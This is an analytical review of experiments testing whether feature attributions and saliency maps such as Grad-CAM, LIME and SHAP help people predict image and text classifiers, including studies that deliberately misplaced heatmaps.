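Widely used maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, can be wrong. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* and reported that its maps were more faithful to the network than those of earlier methods. But Grad-CAM multiplies every cell in a channel's grid by the channel's average gradient, including cells that the later layers ignore. Suppose a channel has two cells, one for the top half of a photo and one for the bottom, with activations of 2 and 4. The later layers use only the top cell, so the gradients are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 0.5, giving the top half a score of 1 and the bottom half a score of 2. The map is therefore brightest on the half that has no effect on the output. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would have given scores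 of 2 and 0.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) pointed out this flaw and proposed a variant without the averaging. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image network with some of its weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 24% of every photo could not influence the output. The network still had the right label among its top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet photos. They then tested it on images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden bottom part. Grad-CAM and most of the related methods also highlighted much of the hidden part.

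Most networks have no such blind strip, so this is close to a worst case. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested attribution methods in a controlled setting where the correct attributions were known, and Grad-CAM found most of the pixels that counted in favour of the output. Grad-CAM's maps in the earlier human experiments may therefore have been accurate or badly wrong, and we can't determine which from the participants' scores alone.

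### True weights against random ones

One way to avoid wrong attributions is to use a model so simple that its own weights explain its predictions. Arora and colleagues did this with their linear detector of fake hotel reviews. Participants who saw the weights still did not predict the detector's outputs reliably better than those who didn't.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a larger experiment on a different task. They showed each of 796 crowd workers ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, with a bar chart of feature scores for each model. For each pair, the workers picked the model they thought was more accurate. Some charts showed the actual weights of linear models and others showed SHAP values. A placebo group saw random numbers.

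Workers shown random numbers as a placebo explanation picked the better model 54.8% of the time. Those shown the true weights were right 50.9% or 54.2% of the time, depending on the type of linear model, and those shown SHAP values were right 61.6% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they saw. That strategy would have been right for five of the ten pairs in one version of the task and six in the other, and the group scored 49.5% and 60.2% on those versions.

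Overall, workers chose no better with true weights than with random ones, but the task also required knowledge that weights don't contain. One model in each pair was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, and the correct choice was the one that did better on New York listings. To recognise it from its weights, workers had to know what affects prices in New York, so they could have learned a lot about both models and still chosen badly.

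### An oracle map for trains and buses

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, designed an "oracle" map to give away the answer. They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood the directions. They split the other 42 into seven groups of five to seven. One group saw no maps. Each of the others saw maps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or the oracle, either only beside the training examples or beside the test images as well.

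Participants did two tasks, each with 32 training examples. In the first, model selection, they compared two small image networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correctly labelled photos, and the other on photos of cars, vans and trucks that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as trains or buses, so it was in effect a car detector. Participants answered three questions about which network a company should use at a station, and 12 about which network was more likely to classify a particular photo correctly.

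The second task was counterfactual simulation. Participants saw a photo, the output of the correctly trained network, and a copy of the photo with a rectangle blurred. They had to say whether the blur would change the output. The rectangle was 60% of the photo's width and height, so it covered 36% of the photo.

Im and colleagues drew the oracle maps by rule rather than computing them from the networks. If a network had detected a train or bus, its map highlighted a vehicle in the photo, or an arbitrary rectangle if the photo had no vehicle. In the first task, if a network had detected nothing, its map highlighted some other object. When both networks gave the same output, both maps highlighted the same object, more brightly for the more confident network. The difference between the two maps always indicated the correct answer.

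Suppose a test photo shows a car and no train. The car detector's map highlights the car, which means it has reported a train or bus, while the other network's map highlights a tree. A participant who knows the rule can tell that the second network is right. At least one participant worked this out and explained that if a network highlighted a car, they would choose the other one. Another concluded that one network relied on areas with straight lines and the other on areas with rough edges.

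In the blur task, the oracle was less explicit. It highlighted the vehicle if the network had detected one and placed highlights at random if it had not. The highlights were meant to show that blurring the vehicle could change a positive output, and that a negative output would stay the same wherever the image was blurred.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Maps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of the blur |
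|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No map significantly improved accuracy on either task. In the result closest to significance, people who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout scored 19 points lower than the group without maps at choosing the better network (p = .010, corrected threshold .0083). Selvaraju and colleagues had reported that maps based on Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, but here the two Grad-CAM groups did about as well as people without maps.

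These results only weakly support the claim that a perfect map is useless. The groups that saw the oracle throughout did better than the group without maps by 8 points on the first task and 11 on the second. Combining the published intervals gives a range from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 21 on the first task, and from a loss of 5 to a gain of 27 on the second. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the published intervals are only as wide as they would be if every answer came from a different person, but each group's 60 to 105 answers came from a handful of people.

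The results do count against a very strong effect. Someone who fully understood the oracle's maps could have used them to answer all 12 questions about individual photos in the first task correctly, but the group that saw the maps throughout was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

### What people noticed about the two networks

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the networks in their own words, and concluded that explanations did help people describe them accurately. Their counts support this for only one of the two tasks. In the other, model selection, 5 of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned the main difference between the networks, which was false alarms on cars or other vehicles, compared with 1 of the 6 people without maps and 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. These numbers are so small that the oracle maps' advantage could easily be due to chance.

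The pattern was reversed in the blur task. The network never changed a negative output to a positive one after blurring, and 5 of the 6 people without maps noticed this. Only 4 of the 12 people with oracle maps and 3 of the 24 with other maps mentioned it. The gap between 5 of 6 and 3 of 24 would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ .002 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Some people with maps may have noticed the network's behavior but written about the maps instead, or the maps may have drawn their attention away from it. One person with Grad-CAM maps decided that the network had trouble with vehicles seen from certain angles.

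How people used the maps also depended on when they saw them. Of the 18 who had maps only during training, 7 said they had compared test photos with similar examples. Only 1 of the 18 who had maps throughout said so, and most of that group described reading the map for each photo. Im and colleagues suggest that reading each map may have kept people from noticing simple patterns across photos, and may be one reason the oracle helped less than expected.

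### Earlier experiments that varied correctness

The oracle maps were designed to be helpful, so the experiment can't show how much an error in an explanation would matter. To measure that, researchers have to show different people more and less correct explanations of the same outputs. Baer and colleagues note three earlier experiments in which people did worse at a task with an AI's help when the explanations were deliberately wrong than when they were correct. But those experiments didn't measure how well people could predict the AI. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared three levels of fidelity, but measured trust.

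*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which 155 crowd workers tried to identify what a photo showed, with the help of a model's label and a heatmap. Blurring a photo distorts its heatmap, and the researchers had trained a model to produce heatmaps closer to those of the sharp photo. On slightly blurred photos, workers were wrong 18.2% of the time with distorted heatmaps and 9.5% with corrected ones. The correction made no difference on sharp photos, which were already easy to identify, or on very blurred ones, which were too hard.

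This is good evidence that the content of a heatmap can affect people's answers, but the workers were trying to identify the object, not predict the model's output. The paper also acknowledges that a distorted map may accurately show how an ordinary model handles a blurred photo. If so, the map that helped people more described the model less accurately.

### Heatmaps that are wrong by a known amount

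In 2026 Baer and colleagues measured how well people predicted an AI's output when shown heatmaps at four levels of correctness. Nobody knows exactly what the correct heatmap is for a trained network, so they invented both the data and the AI.

Each item was a curve of 200 points. The researchers started with a random walk, in which each point differs from the last by a small random step, and added a bump 30 points long at a random position. Curves with an upward bump belonged to Class A, and those with a downward bump to Class B. The bump had a height of 1, and a random walk with steps of 0.15 typically drifts by about 0.8 over 30 points (0.15 × √30), so the curve was full of peaks and valleys about the size of the bump, and people could not easily tell which one mattered. The researchers asked participants to predict an AI's decisions, but the "AI" was the rule that had generated the curve.

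To make a heatmap, the researchers marked the 30 points of the bump, added random noise at 30% of the points along the curve, and smoothed the result to look like a real attribution. For the less correct heatmaps, they shifted the marked band left or right before adding the noise. A shift of nine points, for example, left 70% of the band on the bump. The four levels of overlap were 100%, 85%, 70% and 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, so any difference in accuracy between the groups should come from the band's position.

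The heatmap stayed on the screen during the test, but it couldn't reveal the answer, because the position of the bump was unrelated to its direction. To answer correctly, people had to look at the curve under the band and know that a peak there meant Class A and a valley meant Class B.

Nobody told participants this rule. The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and worked online. Each saw heatmaps of only one level. They first predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Half the curves belonged to each class, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

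| Overlap with the bump | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from 100% (95% interval) | Named the true pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 |

Less correct heatmaps made people worse at predicting the AI. The losses at 70% and 55% correctness are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = .00012 and .00002), and the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They also assigned people to the groups at random, which makes this much stronger evidence than a correlation across attribution methods.

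### A threshold, or a floor

For each comparison, Baer and colleagues tested whether people's accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20. When heatmap correctness dropped from 100% to 85%, they could neither show a fall nor rule out one that large. A small error in the heatmap may not reduce accuracy at all, or may reduce it by almost 15 points. From 85% to 70%, accuracy fell by 8.1 points (1.9 to 14.2). From 70% to 55%, it fell by only 1.9 points, with an interval from a fall of 7.0 to a rise of 3.2, which rules out a fall of 10 points.

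They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. The data fit a simpler account about equally well, in which accuracy falls steadily until it is close to what people would get by guessing. The first two steps lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points, leaving it at 54.4% at 70% overlap. Another fall of 10 points would have taken it to 44.4%, well below guessing. Ruling out such a fall is therefore only weak evidence that further errors in the heatmaps make little difference.

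The standard deviations support the same conclusion. If everyone in a group guesses on all 20 curves, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The two least correct groups had standard deviations of 13.1 and 12.5, so most of their members were probably guessing or close to it. No one in either group scored above 75%.

It is a little surprising that a 70% overlap was so harmful, since the band still covered 21 of the bump's 30 points. Perhaps a peak cut off on one side, with some ordinary curve on the other, looks more like a slope. Many people in these groups did say the AI used something like the trend of the curve.

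### Half the people learned the rule

With fully correct heatmaps, the average of 69.0% is misleading because people tended to do either very well or little better than chance. Of the 51 people in this group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right. Someone guessing has a 0.6% chance of doing that, so nearly all of these 23 must have learned something. If the other 28 averaged 50%, the successful 23 averaged about 92%. Less correct heatmaps reduced the number of people who succeeded, rather than slightly lowering everyone's score.

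Baer and colleagues can't say why the others failed. All 51 had the same kind of heatmap and about half got enough from it, so the cause wasn't a lack of information. When asked what pattern the AI used, six people in this group described only the heatmap, not the curve. They may not have realised that the heatmap highlighted something they had to look at.

Even the high scorers did not always correctly describe the pattern the classifier used. Only 14 of the 51 participants named the true pattern, peaks and valleys in one place, and 12 of them were among the 23 high scorers. Of the other 11 high scorers, 9 named the wrong feature and 2 reported no pattern. They may still have understood the rule, because abstract curves are hard to describe and someone can have a good feel for which shapes go with Class A without being able to put it into words. But their answers suggest that people can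 predict a model quite well from a correct heatmap and still be unable to tell a colleague how the model works.

Participants' sense of understanding did not reliably reflect how correct the heatmaps were. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, though hardly anyone could predict the AI. Ratings rose with accuracy only in the fully correct group (correlations of .28 to .43). In practice, users don't know how correct their explanations are, so they can't know whether to trust their sense of understanding.

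### From an invented AI to a real one

No group saw the curves without heatmaps. Such a group would probably have scored close to 50%, because the important bump looks like all the others. If so, correct heatmaps raised accuracy by up to 19 points. Without that group, we can't tell whether the 70% heatmaps had no effect or lowered accuracy by drawing attention to the wrong place.

The experiment also did not use a trained model. A real network rarely relies on one feature in one place, so people trying to predict it will usually have to weigh several features against each other. Real attributions can also be wrong in ways other than a slightly misplaced band. In the blinded network, for example, Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted a second area, which might confuse people more or less than a shift does. The 85% and 70% figures apply to a single bump on one kind of curve, and the faithfulness scores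 that researchers compute for real methods measure something different, so the figures can't serve as targets for a real method.

These simplifications should mostly have made the task easier, since the rule was simple, the AI always followed it, and the heatmap showed exactly where to look. Yet more than half of the people with a correct heatmap did not reach 80%, so wrong attributions were not the only obstacle to predicting the AI. Faithfulness still mattered a great deal in this task, because almost nobody succeeded once the heatmap was 30% out of place. But a correct heatmap only showed people where the evidence was, and they still had to work out what it meant.

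## Why feature attributions helped in some tests and not in others

Wrong attributions explain only part of the weak results, and comparing the experiments helps narrow down the other causes. The table lists the main experiments, starting with those in which participants did not see the explanation of the item they had to predict. Effects are differences in the percentage of correct predictions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

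| Experiment | Inputs and explanation | During the test | Comparison | People | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | Huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM | Withheld | No maps | About 30 per group | +21 |
| Colin and colleagues | Leaves, SmoothGrad | Withheld | No maps | About 30 per group | +10 |
| Colin and colleagues | Foxes, six methods | Withheld | No maps | About 30 per group | −6 to 0 |
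| Hase and Bansal | Income records, LIME | Withheld, or for the unedited record | Same people earlier | 3 or 4 | +11 (2 to 20) |
| Hase and Bansal | Film reviews, LIME | Withheld, or for the unedited review | Same people earlier | 3 or 4 | +1 (−9 to 11) |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Cats and horses, LRP | Withheld | No maps | 64 | +6 (0 to 11) |
| Arora and colleagues | Hotel reviews, five kinds of help | Withheld | No highlights | 173 | −2 to +3 |
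| Pruthi and colleagues | Film reviews, LIME and attention | Withheld | Random highlights | 30 | −7 and −6 |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) | Income and rearrest records, two LIME explanations | Withheld | Same people earlier | 26 | +35 and −10, answered items only |
| Chromik and colleagues | Loan applications, SHAP | Withheld | Guessing | 147 | +12 and +10 |
| Rawshan and colleagues | Wine and mushrooms, fixed weights | Both | Decision tree | 340 | +8 (wine, hidden), −13 (mushrooms, visible) |
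| Im and colleagues | Blurred photos, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM | Both | No maps | 42 | +1 to +8, none significant |
| Nguyen (2018) | Film reviews, LIME | Visible | Random highlights | 8,100 judgements | +33 |
| Treviso and Martins | Film reviews, selected words | Visible | None | 2 | None measured |
| Chen, Johnson and colleagues | Two-feature inputs, LIME | Visible | No explanation | 40 | +21 |
| Baer and colleagues | Curves, correct heatmaps | Visible | Heatmaps 55% correct | 99 | +17 (9 to 24) |
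| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Questions about photos, three kinds of display | Visible | Feedback alone | 280 | None significant |
| Shen and Huang | Mislabelled photos, five maps | Visible | Photo alone | 105 in the second run | −8 and −10 |

Whether people could see the explanation during the test matters a great deal, but it doesn't fully explain which tests showed a gain. The largest gain was in Nguyen's experiment, where people could see the highlights during the test, but Shen and Huang's workers could see five maps and did worse. Colin's participants gained 21 points on huskies from maps they had seen only beside other photos.

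### What the task demanded

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. Of these studies, 47 compared people's performance with maps to their performance with no explanation. Maps improved performance in 26 of the 47, had no effect in 33 and worsened it in 14. The counts total more than 47 because one study can have several outcomes, such as better performance on one kind of photo and worse on another. Müller warns against reading much into the percentage of studies with each outcome, since worse performance in a single condition counts as much as an improvement in every condition.

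Sorting the studies by the question that participants answered did not bring order to the results. Among those that asked people to predict a model's output, none found a consistent benefit. Müller got further by asking what people had to work out in order to answer:

| What people had to do | What the maps did |
|---|---|
| Find a bias or fault in the model | Helped, with the most consistent evidence |
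| Learn how an accurate model separates similar classes | Helped in both studies |
| Work out which image features affect the model's performance | Mixed results |
| Understand why the model mislabels images | Did not help in any of three studies |
| Classify everyday objects themselves | Helped only against weak comparisons, such as guessing |
| Classify difficult images, such as medical scans | Rarely helped |
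| Learn a visual category, with maps as feedback | Helped in both studies |

Müller's categories fit the experiments by Colin's team, in which maps helped with huskies (a bias) and leaves (an accurate model), but not with foxes (a model's mistakes). This fit is limited evidence for the categories, because Müller derived them from the studies and their outcomes. Some categories also include very few studies. The one for similar classes has only two, Colin's and a later one by Fel and colleagues, and both used leaves. Müller set no minimum standard of quality for the studies, and only 53% of them reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

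In both runs of Shen and Huang's experiments, maps lowered accuracy on mistakes caused by the background by about 20 points. Müller's review covers these experiments but concludes that maps help people understand mistakes that come from spurious cues, such as a background, which is hard to reconcile with the results. Perhaps maps helped Colin's participants because they saw 15 photos from a classifier that kept making the same kind of mistake, so they could learn that snow meant "wolf". Shen and Huang's workers saw photos and labels from many classes, so a highlighted background in one photo didn't help them with the next.

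### Whether the same features come back

Two film reviews may share few of the words that decide their labels. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 reviews with LIME weights for five words in each, so they saw weights for at most 80 different words. A new review would probably contain few of them. The census income records all had the same columns, so a weight for education at least concerned information that every new record also contained.

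Recurring columns might explain why LIME seemed to help more with tables than with text, but they would matter only in the forward test. In the counterfactual test, participants could see the explanation for the sentence they were working on, so it made no difference whether its words appeared elsewhere. If recurring columns were the cause, LIME's advantage on tables should come mainly from the forward test. Hase and Bansal's published averages combine the two tests, so they can't be used to check this, and the advantage itself may be due to chance.

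Other experiments suggest that recurring features are not enough for people to predict a classifier. "Chicago" and "my" recur often in the hotel reviews, and people who studied the highlights learned that both counted towards "fake". They still could not predict the classifier's output, because it depended on the sum of about a hundred weights. In Chromik's loan table, the same columns appeared for every borrower, but the same value could raise the predicted risk for one borrower and lower it for another, and participants struggled to generalise.

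Attributions seem to help when they point to something that people can recognise in new inputs and that largely determines the output by itself. Snow met both conditions in the husky photos. Colin's participants could recognise it in any photo, even though no patch of a photo ever reappears exactly. People could also recognise the word "Chicago" in new inputs, but it didn't largely determine the output by itself.

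### Where the model looked, and what would change its answer

Colin's team thought the maps failed on foxes because they mark a feature without showing what about it matters. Müller, after comparing the 68 studies, similarly concludes that maps help when the hard part is knowing where to look. In chess, for example, players choosing a move need to know which squares matter. One kind of map helped experienced players, while two others, which marked too few or too many squares, made them do worse.

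Studies that supplied the missing information provide some further evidence. Several research teams combined maps with a clue to what the model had detected in the marked area, such as similar patches from other photos or a score for each concept in the image. In every comparison Müller found, people did better with the combination than with ordinary maps. These results call for some caution, because about half the publications in the review used their user study to support a new technique.

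Baer's experiment is a cleaner test because the correct heatmap showed people exactly where to look, but they had to work out for themselves what mattered there. Nearly half of them did, so a map that shows only the location can be enough for some people when the feature is as simple as a peak or a valley. The failure on foxes is therefore harder to blame on the maps alone.

Attributions can also fail to cover a changed input. LIME, for example, has no score for a word that an edit adds. Rawshan's fixed weights covered every possible wine, so they avoided this problem, but most of the edits people made with them still failed, probably in part because the weights did not put the boundary between the classes exactly where the network did.

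These gaps explain many failed edits and some failures on new photos. They don't explain why people failed to predict the linear detector of fake hotel reviews, because its weights described it completely.

### How much people had to remember

Participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test could not look back at the explained examples, and some found them hard to remember. If memory were the main obstacle, people should do much better when an experiment doesn't require them to remember the examples.

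Arora's team mixed the test reviews with the training reviews, but highlights still made no reliable difference to people's guesses. In Alqaraawi's and Colin's studies, participants could look at the example photos and their saliency maps while predicting, but they gained only 6 points in Alqaraawi's study and nothing on foxes in Colin's.

Hiding the decision tree hurt Rawshan and colleagues' participants much more than hiding the weights did, so memory clearly matters for some kinds of explanation. But memory is unlikely to explain why attributions in particular failed, because a short list of important features is about as easy to remember as any explanation in these experiments.

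### Expecting the model to judge as people do

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people begin with a wrong picture of the model. On their account, people expect a classifier to label a photo as they would themselves. They then read a saliency map by comparing it with the areas they would have marked to justify each label. Yang and colleagues write this as Bayes' rule:

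P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x).

Here x is the photo, e is the map, c is a possible label, and the sum runs over all possible labels. P(c | x) is how likely the person thinks label c is before seeing the map. p(e | c, x) is how well the map fits that label, which the theory sets to λ exp[−λ(1 − s)]. The similarity s is 1 if the map matches the area that people would mark for the label and 0 if the two do not overlap. The number λ controls how strongly a worse match counts against a label.

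Suppose a photo shows a toaster with a quill beside it, and someone is 80% sure that the classifier answered "toaster". The map mostly covers the quill, so its similarity is 0.8 for "quill" and 0.2 for "toaster". With λ = 4, seeing the map multiplies the person's odds of "quill" by exp(4 × 0.6), or about 11. The odds rise from 0.25 to 2.8, so the person now thinks "quill" is 73% likely.

If both similarities had been 0.7, as they might be for two species of fox with very similar ears, the map would have left the odds unchanged. The theory thus gives a precise version of Colin's explanation for the foxes, at least for people who can see the map of the test photo.

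To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 photos and asked which of two labels ResNet-50 had given each one. One option was always the true label. The classifier had correctly chosen it for 30 photos and had chosen the other option for 59. The 41 people without maps picked the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had given it for only a third of the photos. The 46 people with maps matched the classifier's answer 14 percentage points more often when it was wrong and about 3 points less often when it was right. Maps made people less accurate at predicting the classifier's answer on 33 of the 89 photos.

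The theory's predictions for each photo correlated strongly with the answers of people who saw maps (ρ = .86). Some of that agreement comes from the theory's starting belief, P(c | x), which Yang and colleagues took from the answers of the group without maps. The full theory predicted the answers better than this starting belief alone (p = .006), so the comparison with the map also improves the predictions. But participants could see the map while answering, and the map was generated from the classifier's answer. If the map highlights a quill, people can pick "quill" without learning anything they could use on the next photo.

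Several earlier results fit the idea that people assume the model judges as they do. Alqaraawi's participants expected the network to be right far more often than it was. The large gain on huskies also fits this idea, because few people would identify a wolf by the snow around it.

Saliency maps helped Yang's participants when the classifier made mistakes, but did not help Shen and Huang's workers, who saw only mistakes. The two results may be compatible, because the maps may have helped Yang's participants mainly by getting them to abandon the true label as their guess. Shen and Huang's workers didn't need maps for that, since Shen and Huang told them the true label was wrong and did not offer it as an option.

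Müller also reports that maps tend to help more with a model's mistakes than with its correct answers when the task is to understand the model. Two of the four studies Müller cites for this come from Yang's group. Maps would produce a similar pattern if they only made people more sceptical, although in Yang's experiment the loss on correct answers was much smaller than the gain on mistakes.

The theory explains less where people have no useful judgement to project. Hardly anyone can recognise a fake hotel review, and nobody has prior opinions about Baer's artificial curves, yet people still found the classifiers hard to predict in both cases. A bad explanation does seem to do more damage when people lack intuition about the task. Müller found that the quality of a map usually had little effect on performance, for instance when people estimated the age of a face, which they could look at directly.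 In Baer's experiment, where people depended on the heatmap, misplacing it by 30% removed most of its benefit.

This theory is easy to confuse with a formal argument by Chen and colleagues. They argue that people can use an explanation to predict a model without having intuitions about the task, but need those intuitions to learn the correct label or spot the model's errors. For example, a map that marks the snow is enough for someone to predict that the model will label the next snowy photo "wolf", but if the photo shows a husky, they have to recognise the dog to know that the label is wrong.

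The argument helps explain failures in tasks such as Dinu's, where workers needed some knowledge of Airbnb prices to choose the better model. For simulation, it shows only that explanations *may* help without such intuition, which is compatible with every result in the table.

### Gains too small for the experiments to detect

An experiment has an 80% chance of producing a significant result when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. Hase and Bansal's tests of LIME could therefore reliably detect only gains of about 13 points or more on each dataset. Alqaraawi's experiment could detect gains of about 8 points, as could Arora's comparison between LIME and no highlights. Alqaraawi's design would need about 150 people instead of 64 to detect a gain of 5 points.

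Many of the null results are therefore compatible with a small benefit. A larger benefit hidden by chance seems unlikely, because most of the estimates should still be positive in that case. Arora's five estimates average less than 1 point, Pruthi's two are negative, and people did worse with five of the six methods that Colin's team tried on foxes than they did with no map.

Chance can't account for all the variation either. Colin's team used the same procedure and groups of the same size for the husky and fox problems, yet Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points on one and lowered it by 6 on the other. Each result has an interval of roughly 5 points either way, so a gap of 27 points must reflect a difference between the two problems.

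Comparisons between experiments are much less reliable. Nguyen tested LIME on film reviews, as did Hase and Bansal, but their experiments differed in whether people could see the explanation, what the baseline was, how many of the classifier's errors were included, how long the texts were and who took part. Showing the explanation is the most likely cause of the gap between 33 points and 1 point, but no experiment on these reviews has changed only that.

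### Missing information, or information people did not use

People may fail to benefit from an explanation because the information they need is absent or because it is in a form they cannot use. SimEvals, the automated tests by Chen, Johnson and colleagues, can help tell these cases apart by giving a small neural network the same information as a participant. If the network does well and people do badly, the information was available.

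The researchers compared software and people on two tasks. One was the two-feature question, framed as whether a piece of furniture would cost more if it were longer. The other was to judge whether a model's training data contained a fault. The researchers had introduced the fault by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age, and they showed people scatter plots of scores for 1,000 records. The table gives the software's accuracy with the most data it received.

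| Task and explanation | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Price, LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Price, SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Price, no explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Faulty data, SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Faulty data, LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Faulty data, model output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

SHAP failed on the price question because its scores do not show whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the price. Suppose the price is 30 − (length − 12)², and lengths are spread evenly between 7 and 17. The average price is then about 21.7. An item of length 11 and an item of length 13 both cost 29, so SHAP gives length a score of about +7.3 in each case. Adding one unit of length raises the first item's price to 30 but lowers the second's to 26. Someone who sees +7.3 cannot tell which will happen. Participants also could not learn where the peak was, because every item in the experiment came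 from a different price curve. LIME's weight is roughly the slope of the curve, about +2 for the first item and −2 for the second, so its sign shows the direction of the price change.

LIME's explanations contained the information people needed, but many did not use it. Scores among people who saw LIME had a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 13 for people without explanations, which suggests that some learned to read the sign while others kept guessing. Baer's participants with correct heatmaps split in much the same way.

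The ranking of LIME and SHAP reversed on the faulty data, where SHAP's plots were far more informative and people did better with them. No attribution method seems to be informative in general, because what it leaves out depends on the question.

The same approach shows how much leakage inflated the software's accuracy at predicting the income model. After 16 training items, the software's accuracy was 82.3% without LIME and 94.2% with LIME's full display. When the researchers removed the extra numbers, including the output of LIME's own linear model, and left only the weights, accuracy was 86.3%. The extra numbers accounted for about two thirds of LIME's apparent advantage, and the remaining 4 points are uncertain.

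A failure by the software is weaker evidence than a success, because the software may only need more examples. On the price question with LIME, the neural network was right 94.5% of the time after 16 examples. When the researchers replaced it with a set of decision trees, which received the same information, accuracy was 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. A person with 15 practice items may also need more examples. The same may be true of Chandrasekaran's workers, who did not measurably benefit from Grad-CAM maps that a network trained on far more photos could use.

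There is little evidence on whether SimEvals match human results in realistic settings. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared them with an earlier user study on fraud detection, and neither found a difference between three explanation methods. Because the user study had limited statistical power, this agreement is weak evidence that SimEvals predict human results. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) considers it unrealistic for now to replace people with such simulations, because biases in human reasoning also affect the outcome. Yang and colleagues add that a simulated user that is itself a black box cannot explain how people interpret what they see.

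### Language models in place of participants

Some researchers now use a language model as the predictor. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about a passage of text. No people made predictions, and the models under study wrote free-form answers instead of choosing a class, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well people can predict a classifier.

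Hong and Roth showed GPT-5-mini a smaller model's answer to one question and had it predict that model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. They tested attributions in words, such as a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain sentence, and the models' own accounts of their reasoning. The table gives the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions, as a range over the three smaller models.

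| Explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Most important sentence and word | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Single words did not help even GPT-5-mini, a capable language model that had no trouble remembering them. This supports the view that isolated words often carry too little information. Whole sentences worked much better, but the reason is unclear, because the model already had the passage and the sentence behind one answer may not matter for another question.

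The gain from step-by-step reasoning is larger, but less of it is specific to the individual models than it seems. When GPT-5-mini received Llama's reasoning and predicted the other two models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. Most of the benefit apparently came from help with the passage, which any of the models might have provided. In one of the successes that Hong and Roth print, the model notes in its reasoning that the passage does not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asks when that office was founded.

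Hong and Roth also trained a small "student" model on the explanations and then tested it without them, much as Pruthi's team had done. Only the step-by-step reasoning consistently helped. The gains GPT-5-mini had made when it could see attributions mostly did not carry over to the student. They leave open how closely a language model's predictions resemble those of a person given the same explanation.
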